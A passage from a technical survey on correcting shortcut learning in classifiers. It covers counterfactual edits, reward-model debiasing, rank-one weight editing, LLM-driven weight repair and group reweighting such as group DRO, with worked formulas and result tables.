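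The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "follows". A model may label a pair "follows" just because nearly every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Networks trained with or without the edits got less than 10% right on a test built to expose this error. An engineer can catch such problems before training by counting how often each suspected cue occurs with each label, both in the original data and after adding the edits.

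Cue-changing pairs can also be incomplete because the editor considers only one reading of the original. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, whatever the reviewer thinks of the product. An editor sees a helpful review with a positive tone, assumes the writer is sincere, and writes a negative version with the same label. But the writer might be sarcastic, and in this example sarcastic reviewers sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like. The editor never writes a neutral version, so nothing in the pair stops the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend that editors consider every likely reading of the original. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test it on real reviews.

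### Constraints and looser edits

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and try to reduce it during training in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that relatively few features decide a film review's label, so edits can cover most of them, while sentence pairs have many more. This is consistent with the better results on reviews.

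They add two penalties to the usual loss. One treats the originals and the edited copies as separate environments and penalises the model if rescaling its output would lower the loss on either. The aim is to keep features that work in both, including some that nobody edited. The other penalty concerns the feature vectors h and h* of a pair. It ignores the part of each vector that affects the class scores and compares the rest, h⊥ and h*⊥:

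‖h⊥ − h*⊥‖²

This term pushes the model to represent the unedited context the same way in both versions, so it can't use differences in that representation to predict the label.

The penalties raised average accuracy on texts from other sources by 1.0 to 5.9 points. With the human edits, RoBERTa went from 91.6% to 93.0% on reviews and from 71.0% to 72.7% on MultiNLI. The largest gain, from 81.6% to 87.5%, came from training on reviews that a program had edited by swapping words. But RoBERTa reached 90.3% after training on the original reviews alone, so the penalties undid only part of the damage from poor edits.

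Workers making minimal edits mostly change words and leave the structure of a sentence alone, so a model trained on their edits can still neglect structure. For example, RoBERTa trained with edits gave a negative label to a favourable sentence that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". It seems to have reacted to "predictable" and missed the turn at "but". Fan and colleagues found that their penalties corrected this error.

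Better edits could address the same problem directly. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write versions of reviews with larger changes and more varied wording. Training on these versions improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of review, and in some settings worked better than training on the human edits. However, a larger edit changes more things at once, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered.

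### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edits much cheaper to produce, but the edits are not reliably good. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three models to edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its answer. On sentence pairs, the direct edits succeeded only 34% to 51% of the time. Some of those failures may have been good edits that the classifier misclassified. But the researchers also found edits that copied the original or relied on negation, and training on the edits had mixed effects on accuracy and robustness. *Macro* (2026) reports that edits from a simple prompt lowered accuracy on two datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from its own more elaborate method raised it on both. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, also got better results by giving the model feedback and having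 it revise each edit several times.

Even a fluent edit with the right label may be too narrow. According to *LIBERTy* (2026), language models edit much as people do, making small changes that reflect assumptions about a concept, so replacing the workers with a language model doesn't by itself make the edits more diverse.

A more deliberate design has given better results in reward models, which score the answers of a language model so that training can favour the better ones. Reward models often learn to prefer long or neatly formatted answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used both kinds of pair. A language model first listed qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrote answers to be better or worse in one of them. These pairs teach the reward model which differences should count. For the opposite lesson, the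 researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie, since neither answers it. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the function that turns it into a probability of preferring one answer, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ = 0. Nobody has to name the irrelevant cues in advance, because the two answers already differ in length, style and much else.

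With one nine-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. A rival method that also adds training examples reached 82.5%. Every version with ties did better than the version with quality edits alone, so the two kinds of pair seem to complement each other. Average accuracy was higher than the rival's in all six combinations of model and scoring method, but accuracy on difficult chat questions was lower in three of them.

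Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, targeted five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one cue and trained reward models to prefer the plainer version. The models then disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of comparisons, down from 39.4%, and their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Labelling the exaggerated answer as worse, instead of as a tie, could teach a new bias, because people sometimes prefer a list.

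### Edits made by image generators

For images, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the faulty classifier to guide the edits. An image generator alters a photograph until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher", which can be a person, then judges whether the feature that matters has changed. If a classifier for blond hair no longer predicts "blond" after the generator turns a blond woman into a blond man, it was relying on sex. The researchers add the new picture to the training data with the label "blond", retrain the classifier and repeat the process, so later edits can reveal further shortcuts.

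The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, in per cent. The first four datasets had a strong artificial link between shortcut and label, and 1,000 training images.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | Best of five other methods | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
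| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle | Size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

In this comparison, the other methods had the advantage of perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues did not need. But in most experiments their teacher was a second classifier trained on additional data without the artificial shortcut, and an engineer who had such data could use it to repair the model directly. A human teacher also worked well on the squares, the simplest task, while a teacher who accepted and rejected pictures at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

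Other recent work supports the general approach. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 12% higher than with standard training. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a faster image editor in the same cycle of editing, judging and retraining.

The choice of editor matters a great deal. On the cancer images, Bender and colleagues replaced their editor with three earlier ones and left the rest of the method unchanged. Accuracy was 55.3% before the repair and 78.7% after it with their own editor, but only 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4% with the other three. They attribute the failures to edits that never reached a usable result, a preference for features that occupy few pixels, and a lack of diversity. A classifier can't learn to ignore the colour of a whole tissue slide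 from an editor that is unable to change it, however many images the editor produces.

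## Editing the classifier's rule in its weights

Training on counterfactual pairs relies on the training procedure to find weights that treat both members of a pair correctly. Rule editing can start from the same kind of pair, but it specifies the change to the weights much more directly. Suppose an engineer has a picture of a van on a road and a copy in which snow covers the road. The edit changes one layer of the network so that its output for the snowy road matches its earlier output for the clear road. The later layers then receive roughly the same input as for an ordinary road, whichever vehicle is on it.

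Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed this method for networks that generate images in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, and Santurkar and colleagues adapted it to classifiers.

### A layer as a memory

A layer's weights form a matrix W, which turns an input vector k into an output vector v = Wk. Bau and colleagues treat the layer as a memory that returns the *value* v when given the *key* k. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently proposed this idea in the 1970s. Many image networks apply the same weights at every location in a picture, so a key describes what is at one location, such as a patch of snowy road. Similar patches in different pictures tend to have similar keys.

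Storage is simplest when the keys k₁, k₂, … have length one and are at right angles to each other. The matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

then returns the right value for every key. Multiplying it by k₁, for example, gives v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁) + …, where the first bracket equals 1 and all the others equal 0. An engineer could replace v₁ without affecting any other key. But keys with 512 numbers leave room for only 512 such directions, and a real layer has to handle far more keys than that. The keys therefore overlap, and changing the value for one of them also changes the values for others.

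Suppose the layer should return a new value v* for the key k*. Many matrices would do this, so Bau and colleagues look for the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. Let W be the current weights, W′ the edited weights, and K a matrix whose columns are the ordinary keys. The problem is then to

minimise ‖(W′ − W)K‖² subject to W′k* = v*

A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, turns this into the equation

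(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ

where Λ is a column of unknown numbers, one for each output of the layer. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives the edit:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement that W′k* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The terms have the following meanings:

- v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the present one. It determines what the edit adds to the layer's output.
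- k* determines which inputs the edit affects. The more an input's key overlaps with it, the more that input's output changes.
- C records which features are common in ordinary keys, and which occur together. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from the directions that ordinary keys use most.
- k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is a single number that scales the edit so that the output for k* lands exactly on v*.

Since Λ is a column and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row, their product is a *rank-one* matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The direction of these rows depends on the key and on C but not on the desired value, so Bau and colleagues compare a rule to "a line of memory" whose content one can overwrite. The rank-one restriction leaves little freedom to memorise an example. One layer they describe has 1,179,648 weights, but an edit to it involves choosing only the 2,304 numbers in Λ.

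The method needs two adjustments in practice. A patch of road covers several locations, each with its own key, so Santurkar and colleagues replace k* in the formula with d, the single direction that best summarises all the keys (their top eigenvector):

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

After multiplying by W, a real layer typically also rescales the result and sets negative numbers to zero, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. The method therefore finds Λ by gradient descent, keeping the direction C⁻¹d fixed.

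### Why an edit spreads, and why it can do harm

A layer with two inputs and two outputs can show how an edit affects inputs that nobody supplied. Let the first number in a key measure snow and the second measure clear road. Before the edit, the layer passes its input on unchanged, so W is the identity matrix. Let C be the identity too. The edit should map the key for snow, k* = (1, 0), to the output for clear road, v* = (0, 1).

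The formula gives Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), in that order.

| Key | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 × (−1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 × (−1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | None |

The key (0.8, 0.6) was not part of the edit, but its output moves 0.8 times as far as that of k*. This factor is the overlap between the two keys, k*·k = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6. In general, the output for any key k changes by

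(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change is useful if (0.8, 0.6) comes from a snowy road under a bus, which is how an edit made with a van can help with buses. But if the same key comes from a ski slope, the edit removes evidence the classifier needs. The calculation uses only keys and values, so it treats both cases the same. The damage is severe in this small example because the first output is now zero for every key, and the later layers can no longer distinguish snow from road. A layer with hundreds of dimensions would keep many other differences between a ski slope and a road.

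Using C can reduce the damage, but it protects common inputs more than rare ones. Suppose the ordinary keys are one copy each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and nine copies of (0.8, 0.6). The common key's output now moves only 0.19 times as far as that of k*, instead of 0.8 times. But the output for (0, 1), which the simple edit did not change, moves from (0, 1) to about (1.02, −0.02). The later layers would now receive something like "snow" for a clear road. Because the edit minimises the total disturbance over all keys, it can disturb a rare kind of input to protect a common one, as minimising the average loss can in standard training. More dimensions make it easier to avoid both kinds of damage, but rare inputs are still the least protected.

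Bau and colleagues measured how much restricting the direction helped when they edited generators of churches and faces. They changed domes into spires, using up to ten directions, and made faces smile. The table compares their method with two less restricted ways of learning from the same examples. "Unwanted change" is a score for visible differences in the rest of the picture, where 0 means none.

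| Method | Dome pixels changed (%) | Unwanted change | Smiling faces (%) | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | – | – | 78.4 | – |
| Edit in restricted directions | 92.0 | 0.02 | 84.4 | 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7 | 0.29 | 90.9 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 41.2 | 0.36 | 85.8 | 0.40 |

The restriction greatly reduced unwanted changes in both tests. It also gave the largest intended change for domes, but not for smiles.

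### From a pair of images to an edit

Santurkar and colleagues edit a classifier using an image x and an altered copy x′. The keys are the chosen layer's inputs for x′, and the values are its outputs for x. In the snow repair, the keys represent snowy road and the values represent the same stretch of road without snow. The values should therefore represent something the classifier already handles well.

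An outline of the altered region can limit the keys and values to that region. In the large test described below, however, the edit worked better when the researchers used the whole image. They suggest that including the unaltered parts helps the layer keep returning its old values there.

The snow edit changed the last convolutional layer of the VGG16 classifier. The evidence that an edit made with a police van helped other classes comes from photographs of seven of those classes, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. The researchers found only about 20 suitable photographs per class, and nine of traffic lights, so one photograph could change a class's accuracy by five points or more.

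The test for damage, in which the classifier lost only three correct answers on 246 ImageNet photographs with snow, was also fairly mild. These photographs were unusually easy for the classifier, which had been right on 92% of them before the edit, compared with 73.7% of all ImageNet test images. When the classifier labels a picture by a wide margin, it can lose some of the evidence and still get the label right, so pictures on which it is less certain would be a stricter test.

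The repair of CLIP shows how an edit can remove a shortcut. Six household objects, including a mug and a wine bottle, were photographed in three versions: plain, with a blank sheet of paper attached, and with "iPod" handwritten on the paper. CLIP recognised the objects with blank paper but made errors when the paper had writing on it, so the writing caused the errors. The edit used the handwritten word as the key and a blank area as the value.

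One version of this edit used a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten "iPod" label. Another used an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Each corrected every error in the test without much loss of accuracy on real iPods. The typed version's success is better evidence because the correction had to carry over to handwriting and other objects. But the test covered only one word, so it doesn't show whether CLIP would still misread a mug labelled "pizza".

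### How many images the edit needed

Santurkar and colleagues built their larger test, the one with wooden wheels, by altering photographs automatically. One program found a concept, such as grass or a wheel, and another gave it one of eight styles, such as snow, graffiti or wood. They kept combinations that lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes. They excluded changes that would hide the object itself, such as turning every dog to wood, because a model couldn't then be expected to tell a poodle from a terrier.

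Each repair used three or ten pairs of images from a single class. The benefits of editing carried over to other classes, while fine-tuning usually made the model worse on them. This is probably because fine-tuning uses the label, so the network can learn that wooden wheels mean "car". Editing doesn't use the label, so it can't teach the network this particular shortcut. Adding more examples from the same class improved the results of editing on all classes, but improved those of fine-tuning only on the class in the repair set.

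The rank-one restriction mattered here as well. Without it, the edit corrected fewer errors in both the original class and the others, probably because the extra freedom let the layer overfit the few examples.

The edit needed more data than those three or ten pairs, though. The researchers computed C from the whole unlabelled test set. They also had to choose which layer to edit and what learning rate to use, which for VGG16 meant up to 20 combinations. They chose using validation images that showed the altered concept in several classes, and allowed only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 points. For the snow and "iPod" repairs, they used settings that had worked well in this large test.

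Fine-tuning's settings were chosen with the same help, so the comparison is fair for a repair set drawn from one class. But an engineer who has validation pictures of snowy buses, trucks and scooters could also fine-tune on them, and the experiment doesn't show that editing would beat fine-tuning on such a varied set.

### What an edit does to robustness

An edit can leave accuracy on ordinary test images almost unchanged and still make a model more fragile. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, looked for this by testing edited models on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures. They used 136 combinations of concept and style, made with the same kind of program as in the large test by Santurkar and colleagues, and measured two penalties:

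original-task penalty = edited model's accuracy on corrupted ordinary images − original model's accuracy on the same images

editing-task penalty = edited model's accuracy on corrupted images of the failure mode − edited model's accuracy on clean images of the failure mode

For the snow repair, the original-task penalty shows whether the edited model has become worse at recognising blurred pictures in general, most of which contain no vehicles. The editing-task penalty shows how much of its accuracy on vehicles in snow the model loses when those pictures are blurred.

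Both penalties were negative for every editing method in the experiment, so accuracy fell. The original-task result is good evidence of collateral damage because it compares the model before and after the edit on the same images. The editing-task result is weaker evidence. If blur lowered the unedited model's accuracy by 20 points and the edited model's by 22, the penalty would be −22, but the edit could account for only 2 of those points. This penalty is more useful for comparing editing methods.

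Brown and colleagues call the rank-one edit "rewriting". At every strength of corruption, it had a smaller original-task penalty than a method that also matched the outputs of one layer but could change that layer's weights in any direction. It also had a smaller editing-task penalty than two kinds of fine-tuning that changed many layers. The researchers then tried a simpler rank-one edit that learned its own direction and did not use C. They concluded that the limit on rank explains much of the benefit of rewriting, but the simpler edit had a comparatively large editing-task penalty.

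These comparisons have three caveats. The repair sets covered every class in the validation images, so the edits did not have to carry over to new classes, unlike in Santurkar and colleagues' tests. The researchers also found that their code computed C slightly differently from the original method. Finally, a few of the images used for editing, on average 0.2% of the ImageNet validation set, reappeared in corrupted form in the test.

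To limit the damage, Brown and colleagues propose *one-layer interpolation*. The engineer fine-tunes a single layer and then mixes its old weights W with its new weights W′:

(1 − α)W + αW′

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fully changed one. The engineer tries several values in between and chooses an acceptable compromise. The same mixing works for a rank-one edit, where it means multiplying Λ by α. In the two-dimensional example, α = 0.5 would move the output for snow to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between snow and road.

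On the snow task, as α increased, accuracy on snowy vehicles rose and accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. The first part of the gain came with a relatively small loss on ImageNet, so stopping short of α = 1 can be worthwhile. Brown and colleagues also taught a large CLIP model three tasks it did badly: reading handwritten digits, reading house numbers, and estimating distances in street scenes. They compared one-layer interpolation with fine-tuning the whole network and interpolating all its weights.

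For distances, changing one late layer could give better accuracy on the new task than changing the whole network, at the same ImageNet accuracy. It also preserved more accuracy on corrupted images at every α measured. For digits and house numbers, changing the whole network gave the better balance between the new task and ImageNet. Some single layers still preserved more accuracy on corrupted images, but only when α was close to 1. Other layers did worse than the whole network. One-layer interpolation therefore lets the engineer control the damage, but the engineer still has to test several layers, and it doesn't always beat changing the whole network.

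### Editing vision transformers

To edit a rule using Santurkar and colleagues' method, an engineer must know what is unfamiliar in an image, where it is, and which familiar concept should replace it. Many errors cannot be described this way. For example, if a model mistakes a volleyball match for basketball, there may be no region to swap.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, need only one misclassified image and its correct label. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which exchanges information between patches, and a feedforward network, which processes each patch separately. The method has two stages:

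1. A second network looks at the features of the failed image and selects a small set of units in the feedforward networks of blocks 8 to 10.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the image adjusts only the weights of those units, which can be as few as 0.83% of the model's weights.

The second network has to learn which units to select, but there are too few real failures to train it on. Yang and colleagues therefore made artificial failures by pasting a patch of one photograph onto another, which tends to change the model's prediction. The second network learned to select units whose adjustment would restore the original prediction.

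They tested the method on 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, such as volleyballs mistaken for basketballs, and on two groups of generated pictures, with 860 oil paintings in one and 1,092 objects under stage lighting in the other. They repaired the model on one image at a time, then measured accuracy on the other images in the same group. To measure locality, they chose 2,071 unrelated images close to the model's decision boundary, because the model classifies most ImageNet pictures too easily for an edit to change the result. The snow test lacked this stricter control.

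Most methods corrected the prediction for the image used in the repair nearly 100% of the time, but none combined high accuracy on the rest of the group with high locality. ROME, a rank-one edit designed for facts in language models, did not transfer well. LoRA, which adds low-rank changes to the attention layers, preserved unrelated predictions but corrected few other failures. Yang and colleagues' method gave the best compromise. Choosing units at random did significantly worse than their learned selection when the edit involved less than 1.65% of the weights, so learned selection matters most for very small edits. Using two or three failed images instead of one also improved the result.

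The groups of photographs are a limited test of whether an edit repairs a rule. All the pictures in a group have the same correct label, so an edit that makes the model predict "volleyball" more often would correct many of the volleyball pictures without improving how it interprets the scene. The oil paintings and stage-lit objects are more informative because they cover 22 and 32 classes. KE and MEND, two methods that use a trained network to calculate the weight changes, generalised poorly to these pictures. Yang and colleagues chose blocks 8 to 10 by testing on 100 volleyball failures like those in their benchmark, which may slightly favour their method on that group.

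A more recent approach edits a whole class at once. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) uses a vector to represent how a classifier adapted to a class during training. An engineer can reverse this vector to undo a learned behaviour or alter it to correct errors, either by adjusting the model's internal representations or by converting the change into new weights. The engineer doesn't have to outline objects or repair images one by one.

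### Edits made by language models

In 2026, researchers began to let language models choose the edits. Ropinski and Kranz gave this task to several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026). For a repair, the language model received the network's responses to eight misclassified images, along with their correct labels, and to 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. It never saw the images. It could inspect and change any weights but could not use gradients, and it could edit at most eight times.

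Astra and Opus almost always changed the last layer. Opus's edits typically had the form

W′ = W + β(eₜ − eᵧ)dᵀ

where d is a direction in which the failed images differ from the others, and β sets the size of the change. The vector eₜ − eᵧ has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the class that the network wrongly predicted, and zeros elsewhere. This is another rank-one edit, with β(eₜ − eᵧ) in place of Λ. But the snow edit changed an intermediate representation that many classes share, whereas this one moves evidence from one class to another. It can correct sketches of dogs that the network calls horses, but it can't be expected to help with sketches of guitars.

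Ropinski and Kranz score a repair by the share of targeted errors it corrects minus the share of previously correct images outside the target group that become misclassified. On networks with standard training, the average score for correcting misclassified sketches of one class was between 0.72 and 0.82, depending on the network and the language model. For a confusion between two broad classes of ImageNet objects, it was 0.46 with Astra and 0.44 with Opus. Across all tasks, including deliberately moving a concept to a new class, the edits lowered accuracy on the full test set by an average of three to four points. Santurkar and colleagues had allowed a loss of at most 0.25 points, but they could use gradients and many more images.

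Some of this difficulty comes from how the network stores information. Ropinski and Kranz developed a training method that prepares a network for later edits. At each step it makes a temporary rank-one change to the last layer, measures how well the change works on new images and how much it disturbs predictions on others, and adjusts the whole network to improve both. On the difficult confusion task, this raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.74. It made little difference where standard networks were already easy to edit, and it did not prevent the loss of overall accuracy. The training also has to be done before anyone knows which failure will need repair.

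Editing works best when the fault can be reversed exactly. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied faults that arise when engineers move a vision model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide whether a model was faulty, identify the fault and reverse it by editing the weights. It recovered at least 80% of the lost performance in 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones.

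Whether a repair succeeded depended largely on the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 cases, a partly correct one in 8 of 25, and a wrong one in none of 13. A language model may add little once the engineer knows the likely faults. A script that the researchers wrote afterwards, knowing the fault types, repaired 30 of 48 models, while the agent repaired 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script only 4, but the researchers chose these faults because the script did not cover them.

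Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images often recovered only part of the lost performance, and sometimes made the model worse. An engineer should therefore rule out a fault of this kind before trying to edit a rule or collect new examples. But finding one fault doesn't rule out another. In 12 runs on two of the models, the weights of one layer were in the wrong order and a second layer had a smaller fault. The agent never found the smaller fault, and in some of these runs it attributed the remaining errors to the data.

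## Reweighting the groups on which the model fails

Reweighting needs a less detailed diagnosis than rule editing. The engineer only has to label each training example by whether the troublesome cue is present, then retrain the network so that the kinds of example it gets wrong have more influence.

The engineer turns a diagnosed failure into a group by combining the label with the cue, as in waterbirds on land. For a classifier that fails on vehicles in snow, each class of vehicle would form two groups, with and without snow, and someone would have to mark every training image as snowy or not. Research on reweighting also uses two other datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, the cue is sex, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and the cue is whether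 a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as female or Muslim.

There are four main ways to use the groups:

- *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, usually the inverse of its group's frequency.
- *Resampling* draws training examples so that each group comes up equally often, which has the same effect on average.
- *Subsampling* discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest.
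- *Group DRO* minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

Importance weighting, resampling and subsampling all give the groups equal influence. In Waterbirds, landbirds then account for half the influence of the pictures with water backgrounds, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on the training examples in group g. Group DRO looks for the network weights θ that minimise the largest L_g(θ). Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this as

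min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

where the group weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. For any given θ, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, which could make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually. Each step has two parts:

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

θ ← θ − η_θ Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ)

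The first line multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The second line is an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. η and η_θ set the sizes of these two updates, and in practice the algorithm estimates the losses from a small batch of examples. The table shows one update of the group weights with η = 1.

| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(loss) | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
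|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.822 | 0.456 | 0.244 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.830 | 0.445 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.305 | 0.164 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 1.867, gives the new weights. Group C now has almost half the influence on the next training step. Group B loses a little weight although its loss is above the average of 0.525, because C's loss is so much higher. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise C's weight to 0.65. In real training, C's loss should fall as the network learns from it, and the weight then moves to other groups. A smaller η slows the shift. With η = 0.1, the first update would raise C's weight only to 0.267.

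Importance weighting sets each group's weight by the group's size, while group DRO sets it by the group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two after tuning both over the same range of settings, and they implemented importance weighting by resampling. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard training | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
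| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO improved on standard training by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Importance weighting did nearly as well on the images but failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Better fixed weights might exist. For simple models with a convex loss, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO. For neural networks there may be no such set, and finding one would require solving the group DRO problem first.

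### Why the weights can stop mattering

These gains disappear or shrink greatly if the network fits its training data perfectly. When the loss on every example is zero, any weighted sum of the losses is also zero, so the same network is optimal for standard training, importance weighting and group DRO, however badly it does on new images of waterbirds on land.

Reweighting may make no difference even with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which approaches zero without reaching it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Without any other constraint, a linear classifier trained with this loss on data it can separate perfectly ends up with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. Suppose a single feature places two landbirds at 0 and 2 and the waterbirds at 6 and above. The boundary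 settles at 4, halfway between 2 and 6, whether the landbird at 2 counts once or 62 times. But deleting that landbird moves the boundary to 3.

The mathematical result covers linear models, but large networks behave similarly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but with enough training most ratios gave the same result as no weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and reached the same conclusion. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the evidence for this failure comes from cross-entropy and similar losses, so the failure may not occur with every loss.

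In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and 10 each of the others. Under standard training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of this process, both kinds of training end with the same predictions. Weighting changes the order in which the network learns, so it helps most if training stops before the network has learned everything.

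*Regularisation* is any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds, early stopping and a much stronger L2 penalty. The penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which discourages large network weights. They raised λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

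| Regularisation | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | Standard training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Usual amount | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Standard training | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Standard training | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

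With the usual settings, group DRO brought almost no benefit on CelebA or MultiNLI. It did help on Waterbirds, even though the network had fitted the training data perfectly there too. Sagawa and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40 points from combining group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping.

Regularisation made standard training worse on the images. When a network can't fit every example, standard training leaves the errors in the rare group, where they raise the average loss least. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced standard training's accuracy on the worst group's training examples from 100% to 35.7%. With the same penalty, group DRO still reached 97.5%.

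Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a hyperparameter. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the smaller group even when the two groups' losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

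### Discarding data instead

Subsampling avoids the problem of weights losing their effect, because it removes the examples that make the shortcut useful. Idrissi and colleagues found that it works about as well as group DRO on three of four datasets, even though it would keep only about 3% of CelebA and 4% of MultiNLI. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data in per cent. Its last column shows how much the average falls without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty.

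| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Fall with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Resampling to balance the classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 6.5 |
| Resampling to balance the groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
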